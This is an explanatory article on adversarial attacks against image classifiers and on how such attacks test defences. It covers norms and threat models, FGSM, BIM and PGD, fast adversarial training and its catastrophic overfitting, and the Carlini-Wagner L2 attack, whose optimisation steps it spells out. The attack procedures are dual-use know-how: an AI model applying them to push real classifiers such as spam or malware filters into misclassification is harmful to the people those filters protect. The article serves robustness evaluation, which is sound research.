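# Carlini-Wagner, BIM and momentum iterative attacks as tests of adversarial defences

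## What an attack can and cannot show about a defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker can shift a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. Groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently reported this weakness in 2013, and Szegedy's group introduced the term "adversarial example". An adversarial defence is any method that tries to keep a classifier correct on such inputs, for instance by training it on adversarial examples or by filtering the input first. An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, and researchers run attacks on defences to measure how well the defences work.

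Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each of them within a stated limit. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they estimate it by attacking the model, and a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be incorrect, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluation.

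One reason to test a defence with attacks is security, since people do try to get spam and malware past classifiers. Another is that an attack searches directly for rare failures, which random testing is likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

### From pixels to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_C for C classes, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they can serve as probabilities:

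p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Training needs a single number for how wrong the model is on an input whose correct label is y. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it in an equivalent form that makes its behaviour easier to see:

L = log(1 + the sum, over every wrong class i, of exp(z_i − z_y))

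Cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between the correct class's logit and the others. With logits of 5, 2 and 1, and the first class correct, the loss is about 0.07, and it grows as the other logits catch up. An attacker therefore tries to raise the loss, but a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose there are four classes and the first is correct. Logits of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give the right label and a loss of 1.31, while logits of 1.0, 1.1, −5 and −5 give the wrong label and a loss of only 0.75. Many attacks instead use a margin loss, which is based on the gap between the correct logit and the highest of the others.

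An algorithm needs the gradient of a loss to change that loss efficiently. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. A forward pass through the network produces the logits, and one backward pass then produces the whole input gradient. The gradient is exact only at the input x and becomes less accurate as a guide to the loss farther away, so it matters whether an attack takes one large step, like the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or many small ones, like the basic iterative method (BIM).

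### How large is a small change?

Write the attacker's change as δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. Researchers measure its size with a norm, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of squared changes.
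- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed. The most common budget in this literature is 8/255 in L∞. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the original levels, or about 0.031 on the rescaled range.

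Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on the norm. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, almost the same as the 1.73 from turning one black pixel white. But the white pixel is 32 times larger in L∞ and about a thousand times smaller in L0. A robust accuracy is therefore meaningless without its norm and budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, fixes the budgets at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Researchers choose such budgets so that the picture's true label should stay the same.

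None of these norms matches human perception well, and a real attacker need not respect them. Rotating a picture slightly, for example, is a huge change in L2. Carlini and colleagues still defend using the norms, because a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. They add that robustness to norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness to those attackers. Such a test can therefore justify rejecting a defence, but not trusting one that passes.

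### What the attacker wants and knows

The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, the full set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals are mainly either untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "harmless" for a malicious program. Robust accuracy normally refers to the untargeted goal, which an attacker can also achieve by running a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result that needed the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate version of that procedure.

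An attacker with white-box access has the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, and so can compute gradients through all of it. An attacker without this access can still mount a transfer attack by computing adversarial examples on a different model, often one trained to resemble the target, and trying them on the target. Adversarial examples carry over between models often enough for this to work. Most evaluations assume white-box access, following the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

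A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every transfer attacker, because the white-box attacker could have made the same changes. But the failure of one white-box attack does not show that a defence will withstand transfer attacks. Some defences make their gradients useless to the attacker without eliminating adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. A transfer attack can succeed against these defences where a white-box gradient attack fails.

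Researchers can use these terms to state a claim about a defence precisely enough to test it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* gives the example of a claim of 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. An attack that brings accuracy below 90% under those conditions refutes the claim. One that relies on larger changes or another norm does not break the defence, though it may reveal something useful about the model.

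### Two problems and one curve

Gradient-based attacks set out to solve one of two optimisation problems, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort them accordingly. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack takes misclassification as given and looks for the smallest change that achieves it:

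minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the predicted label of x + δ differing from y

Both also require x + δ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. FGSM and BIM are fixed-budget attacks, while the Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack.

The outputs differ in kind. For each input, a fixed-budget attack gives a yes or a no at one value of ε. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance, d(x), and distances answer the question at every budget together. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the robustness curve as

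ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

where an input that the model misclassifies from the start has a distance of zero. Suppose five test images have L∞ distances of 0, 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 11/255. Accuracy without any attack, ρ(0), is 80%. At a budget of 2/255 robust accuracy is 60%, at 4/255 it is 40%, and at 8/255 only the last image survives, which makes 20%. A fixed-budget attack can trace the same curve if the evaluator repeats it at many budgets, or searches for the smallest ε at which it succeeds on each image, but every repetition costs more computation. The curve also offers a way to rank defences without settling on one budget.

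### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

A model is robust at an input if no permitted change to that input produces a wrong label. A successful attack disproves this by finding a single perturbation δ that makes the model err, and anyone can verify the result by checking that δ fits the budget and running one forward pass. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

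If an attack succeeds with a change of size d(x), the true minimum distance, d\*(x), is at most d(x). Because this holds for every input, the measured curve of robust accuracy lies on or above the true curve at every budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

In general, it is not practical to search until certain whether a network has an adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied networks built from additions, multiplications by constants and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget is NP-complete, and that proving none exists is coNP-complete. No known method solves either problem efficiently in all cases. These are worst-case results,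 so attacks may still do well on ordinary networks.

For very small networks, researchers can compute the smallest adversarial change and compare it with what an attack finds. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images with nine wrong target labels each, then used a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, to search for smaller changes. In L∞, the verifier finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, a gap of about 12% when averaged case by case. In many cases, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. Combining attacks helps, and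 Marro and Lombardi, who combined seven on small digit and CIFAR-10 networks, overestimated the true distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

A modest overestimate of the distance can make a vulnerable input count as robust. If the true distance is 7.5/255 and the attack overshoots by 12%, it returns 8.4/255, and the input wrongly counts as robust at a budget of 8/255. These conditions are also favourable to the attack, because the networks are small and were not designed to obstruct it. Where a defence masks its gradients, the error can't be expected to stay within a few per cent, since the attack may find no adversarial examples for inputs that another method breaks easily.

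Upper bounds are also a poor basis for comparing defences. If one defence keeps 50% accuracy under an attack and another keeps 45%, the first may be more robust, or the attack may just be less well suited to it.

A formal certificate proves, for one input, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Melis and colleagues measured both for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in L∞, using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, for the upper bound. A network trained for certification had 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. A network trained on adversarial examples had 41.99% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify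 any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit, and the researchers put the certified share at about zero. The second network may well be more robust, but these results don't prove it. The network trained for certification was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 53.69% against 73.55%.

Certificates do not replace attacks for most models. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), and the certificates that take little compute, which *LipNeXt* (2026) extended to billion-parameter networks, need an architecture built for them. On other large models, the provable lower bound on robustness is usually too far below the true value to be informative, and an attack gives the tighter estimate.

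### Counting the cost in queries

A failed search may have stopped too early, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how much computation the attack used. The computation in one iteration, or update of δ, can vary widely. Cinà and colleagues instead count queries, where one query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. A plain attack makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so 500 iterations use 1,000 queries.

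An attack's step count can be a poor guide to its query count for several reasons. An attack with random restarts runs again from new starting points, so 100 steps with ten restarts use 2,000 queries, not 200. The Carlini-Wagner attack repeats its whole optimisation for each value it tries for a constant in its objective. Some code also computes the gradients of two logits separately and subtracts them, which takes two backward passes where one would do. Query counts can differ widely even between implementations of the same attack. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Cinà and colleagues, two software libraries' versions of DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, used almost the same number of forward passes in L2, 256 and 269. One made 255 backward passes and the other made 1,341, yet the second was less successful.

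## One gradient step or many: FGSM, BIM and PGD, 2014 to 2018

The cheapest gradient-based attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses two queries per image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the input x. For a small change δ to an input with n values,

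L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n

An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δ_i between −ε and ε without regard to the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where g_i is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The whole attack is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

followed by clipping any pixel value that has left the valid range. FGSM ignores how large each g_i is. A pixel value with a tiny effect on the loss moves by the full ε, because under L∞ the extra change costs nothing.

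The same reasoning may explain why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a linear model takes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, this is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only about 1.7m if all the weights are equally large.

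For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM raised the error to 99% with ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. At the same ε, a deep network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images.

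They took such results as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim. ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces, and the line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of them, generally more than a line in a random direction did. FGSM often works, but the linear approximation behind it can therefore be wrong well within the allowed perturbation size.

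### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM). On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255 it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x_0 = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, x_t.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
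4. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. The result is x_{t+1}.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Each step computes x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))). Clipping is always relative to the original image, so the total change stays within ε however many steps the attack takes. A pixel value can also reverse direction if its gradient changes sign.

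Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one pixel level and used min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε measured in levels. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the image reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. A budget of 8 gives 10 steps, 16 gives 20, and 32 gives 36. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after eight steps, with two left.

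For example, suppose an input has two values, a and b, that both start at 0, and the budget is 1, so |a| and |b| can be at most 1. The loss is J = 2a − 2a² + b, and the model misclassifies the input when J exceeds 1.2. The gradient of J is (2 − 4a, 1).

At the starting point the gradient is (2, 1). Both parts are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 3 there, but the true loss is 1, and the attack fails. BIM with four steps of 0.25 goes like this:

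| Step | Gradient before the step | Point after the step | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.625 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.75) | 1.25 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |

BIM passes the threshold at the third step and ends at (0.5, 1), where J = 1.5, the highest loss within the budget. It computes four gradients instead of FGSM's one. A shorter FGSM step would not have worked either. FGSM has to move a and b by the same amount, so it stays on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and cannot reach (0.5, 1). The loss on that line peaks at 1.125, below the threshold of 1.2.

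On a real network, BIM's advantage over FGSM depended on the budget. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but did little more damage until the budget passed 32. BIM produced better adversarial images at budgets below 48. At 128 levels, FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but people could no longer recognise the images.

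### Random starts and restarts

BIM always starts at the original image, so running it twice gives the same result. In this literature, projected gradient descent (PGD) usually means BIM started from a random point within the budget. "Projected" refers to moving an out-of-budget point back to the nearest permitted one, which under L∞ is the same clipping as in BIM. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps. Momentum, a later addition, uses past gradients to change the direction of each step.

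PGD is an old optimisation method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack and also the basis of a defence. They wrote adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

minimise, over the weights, the average over training inputs of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over permitted δ ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights on the images that PGD returns.

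With random restarts, an input counts as robust only if every run fails, which can matter a great deal for an individual image. If one run has a 10% chance of finding an adversarial example, and the runs are independent, 20 runs have an 88% chance. Mądry and colleagues reported the following accuracies for their MNIST network, which they had trained with PGD, at an L∞ budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
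|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Running the 40-step attack 20 times instead of once lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Lengthening a single run to 100 steps lowered it by 1.4 points and took an eighth as much computation as the 20 runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their PGD-trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points.

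*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends restarts especially against models trained for robustness, because they widen the search. But restarts do not always make much difference. When Wong, Rice and Kolter attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 2/255 in *Fast is better than free* (2020), its accuracy was 43.46% with one run and 43.43% with ten.

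Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final perturbations were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, in which case a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks.

Similar losses are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a small increase decides the outcome when an image's highest loss is close to the point of misclassification. The MNIST table suggests that this happens for a few per cent of images. Later attacks also found examples that PGD had missed. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a comparison of low-compute training methods, included a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. The network kept 55.05% accuracy under PGD-10 and 54.17% under PGD-50, which takes forty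 more steps, but only 50.49% under AutoAttack, a different set of attacks.

### Training on one-step examples

Training on PGD examples is slow because every batch needs a new attack, and an attack with N steps needs N extra gradients. Training on FGSM examples needs only one extra gradient per batch. Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way in 2014, weighting the loss on original and FGSM images equally, and their MNIST network's error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But these figures measure the defence only against the attack used in training.

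Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended the method to ImageNet. They replaced half of the images in each training batch with one-step adversarial examples, and found the best results with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the model considers least likely. Accuracies at a budget of 16 levels were:

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
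|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The defence appears to work very well in the first row, but it does nothing useful in the other two, and under BIM the defended network does slightly worse than the undefended one. The middle column also gives reason for caution about BIM, which left the undefended network with 25.9% accuracy, while a targeted attack with the same number of steps left it with less than 1%.

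Networks trained on standard FGSM could be more accurate on attacked images than on the originals. One scored 76.6% on original images, 86.2% on FGSM images with a budget of 2 levels, and 88.7% with a budget of 8. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and then makes a simple, predictable change, so they believed the network had learned to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared when the attack either took many steps or did not use the correct label. They therefore advised against evaluating defences with FGSM on the true label and suggested using the model's predicted label instead.

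That explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels. At some small budgets, the FGSM step pointed slightly against the gradient at the image it reached, so it may have lowered the loss. Under either explanation, higher accuracy with the attack than without it is a sign that the attack is faulty.

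### How a network can defeat its own training attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways a network trained on one-step examples can reach a low training loss. The network can become robust, so that no permitted change produces a high loss. It can also bend the loss surface around each image so that the attack's linear approximation fails. The attack then returns harmless images, which the network classifies correctly, although damaging changes still exist. The training objective does not favour the first solution over the second.

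They examined the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had trained and found the second solution. On 1,000 test images, a one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were on average larger than before (0.17 against 0.10) but pointed in unhelpful directions, which is a form of gradient masking.

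If the misleading curvature is confined to the area around each image, a small random move should escape it. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random step and the other half for a one-step attack. With a total budget of 16/256, this raised the defended network's error to 64.8%, from 26.6% under the one-step attack alone. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step caused 58.3% errors, so a random first step was more useful against this network than a gradient step, even though it required one fewer gradient computation. Transfer attacks were also more effective than the one-step attack computed on the defended network itself, as one-step examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3% errors.

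*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that FGSM is useful in an evaluation only as a check for misleading gradients. A multi-step attack should always do at least as well as FGSM, so if FGSM succeeds where the multi-step attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

Adding the random step to training did not fix the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from their randomised attack, and it reached over 90% accuracy on such examples but only 18.0% under PGD-20. Their main remedy was to compute some training examples on other, fixed networks, whose loss surfaces the network in training cannot alter. The resulting networks were more resistant to transfer attacks, but white-box iterative attacks could still defeat them.

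### Catastrophic overfitting

For a few years researchers mostly regarded FGSM training as a failure. Wong and colleagues then showed that it could work, and named the way in which it usually fails. Their version begins at a point drawn uniformly from the whole budget before taking the FGSM step. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and attacked them with PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts:

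| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
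| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes reasonably robust, and then, within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on PGD images drops to zero while its accuracy on FGSM images rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the collapse at around epoch 13 and notes that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training images, so ordinary checks for overfitting miss it. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse and stopped training in time, as in the second row, by running five-step PGD on just one training batch after each epoch.

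They attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in FGSM's perturbations. Starting from the original image, FGSM changes each value by only −ε, 0 or ε, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. When they ran PGD on collapsed networks, it found perturbations with more intermediate values, like the point (0.5, 1) in the two-variable example, which FGSM cannot reach. Results on MNIST also depended on the kind of random start. Training with the randomised attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which starts from a more restricted set of points, gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Training with the uniform start and a full step gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point.

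Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) disputed this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They found that a random start does not reliably prevent the collapse, and that it helps mainly by making the final perturbation smaller. The failure at a step of 16/255 fits both explanations, since a step that long always ends at −ε or ε, which makes the perturbation larger and less varied. They also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so it is not limited to large networks. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients at nearby points point in different directions, which keeps the linear approximation accurate enough for FGSM to work.

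### Fast adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many more one-step training methods, and the best now come close to PGD training in robustness. Pan and Yao compared more than 20 methods using the same architecture, schedule and data, and trained a network three times with each. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 7,027 seconds. The one-step methods NuAT and LIET reached 50.10% in 2,937 seconds and 49.99% in 2,605 seconds, respectively.

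Some methods still collapse, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also notes. In Pan and Yao's tests, the ELLE method averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, about what two sound runs and one collapsed run would give. Under PGD-10, the same three networks averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so a ten-step attack would hardly have revealed the problem.

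The collapse has no agreed explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that collapsed networks had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that a network has learned to respond to regardless of the rest of the image. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different aspects of the collapse.

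*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines catastrophic overfitting most closely. Measured once per epoch, as is usual, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch of plain FGSM training. More frequent checkpoints showed that the fall took about 75 batches. In a separate series of checkpoints, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, while the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. The training loss differed by only a few per cent between the robust and the collapsed weights, so training had almost no tendency to reverse the change. After the collapse, a test with three PGD steps of 2/255 gave a robust accuracy of 86% on a network that PGD-10 broke almost completely, so a test that takes several steps can still be unreliable.

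A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, at 44% to 46% under PGD-10. Pan therefore reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best. Without the reset, a new one-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With it, the method reached 50.45% under AutoAttack over four runs, none of which collapsed, though so few runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also cannot rescue plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed high, so the reset would not have been triggered.

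## The Carlini-Wagner attack and the fall of defensive distillation, 2016 to 2017

FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, but in 2016 Carlini and Wagner published three minimum-norm attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. Their immediate purpose was to test a training method called defensive distillation. The new attacks succeeded on every image, whereas defensive distillation had cut the success rate of an earlier attack on handwritten digits from about 95% to 0.5%.

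### From a constraint to a penalty

The L2 attack is targeted: it looks for the smallest δ that makes the network predict a wrong class t of the attacker's choice. A label either changes or it doesn't, so this constraint gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the network predicts t, and added f to the quantity they minimised:

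minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the weight of misclassification relative to the size of the change. Szegedy's group had used an objective of this kind in 2013, with cross-entropy as f. Carlini and Wagner added a systematic comparison of ways to choose f, keep the pixel values valid and set c.

An example with a one-value input shows what c does. Suppose f, the lead of the correct class's logit over the target's, is 2 − 4δ until it reaches zero at δ = 0.5, where the label changes, and stays zero after that. With c = 0.1 the objective is lowest at δ = 0.2, so the attack stops well short of the boundary. With c = 0.25 or more it is lowest at exactly 0.5, because beyond that point f is zero while ‖δ‖² keeps growing. A larger c does no harm here because there is only one direction to move in. With thousands of pixel values, a large c makes the early steps follow the direction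 that lowers f fastest, regardless of how much change that takes, and the descent can end at an adversarial example farther from the original input than necessary.

### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table gives the average L2 distance for the easiest of the nine wrong classes, for a random one and for the hardest. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

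| What f is built on | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| The same gap, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
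| Gap between logits | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| The same gap, smoothed | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

The averages cover only successful attacks. The three functions built on plain probabilities seem to do so well on the hardest targets because attacks using them succeeded only in the easy cases. The function based on the gap between logits gave the best results overall, with distances about a fifth smaller than those from cross-entropy.

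The reason is that the constant c stays the same throughout a run, so f needs a slope of roughly the same size from beginning to end. If two classes have logits of 10 and 0, the correct class has a probability of 0.99995, and the slope of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit gap is about 0.000045. At the boundary, where the logits are equal, the slope is 0.5, or 11,000 times larger. A value of c large enough to start the descent is therefore far too large near the end. The logit gap itself has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it avoids this problem.

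Carlini and Wagner measured the same effect on real networks. The average gradient of their cross-entropy objective was 2^−20 around the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. For the objective based on a probability of 0.5, the best c averaged about a million. But the target's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues add in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can far outweigh the distance term.

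The difference between logits and cross-entropy does not explain one row of the table. Cross-entropy towards a target is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, so the first and fifth functions should behave almost identically, yet their distances differ by 20%. The printed formulas don't explain this difference, and at least one must contain an error, since it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The results support avoiding functions that go flat around the original image, but they are weaker evidence that every form of cross-entropy is a poor choice.

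The final attack uses the logit gap with one extra parameter:

f(x′) = max( [largest logit other than z_t] − z_t, −κ )

This is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. With κ = 0, the usual setting, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20, which produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence. For an untargeted attack, Rony and colleagues give the corresponding loss as max(z_y − [largest other logit], −κ), where y is the correct class.

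### Valid pixels and the search for c

Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. BIM clips values after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, because it moves the point they are working from. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, a value far outside this range has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent can't bring it back.

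Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables. They optimised a new variable w for each pixel value and set

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value lies between 0 and 1 for any w. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. This change of variables is well known, but it mattered much less than the choice of f. With the logit gap as f and random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

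Carlini and Wagner ran the descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but more slowly.

That leaves c. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful c usually works well: the resulting distance was within 5% of the best obtainable from any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The complete L2 attack is therefore:

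1. Choose a target class and a value of c.
2. Run Adam on w to minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).
3. If the result is adversarial, lower c. If not, raise it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as a binary search, and keep the closest adversarial example.
5. Round every pixel value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store.

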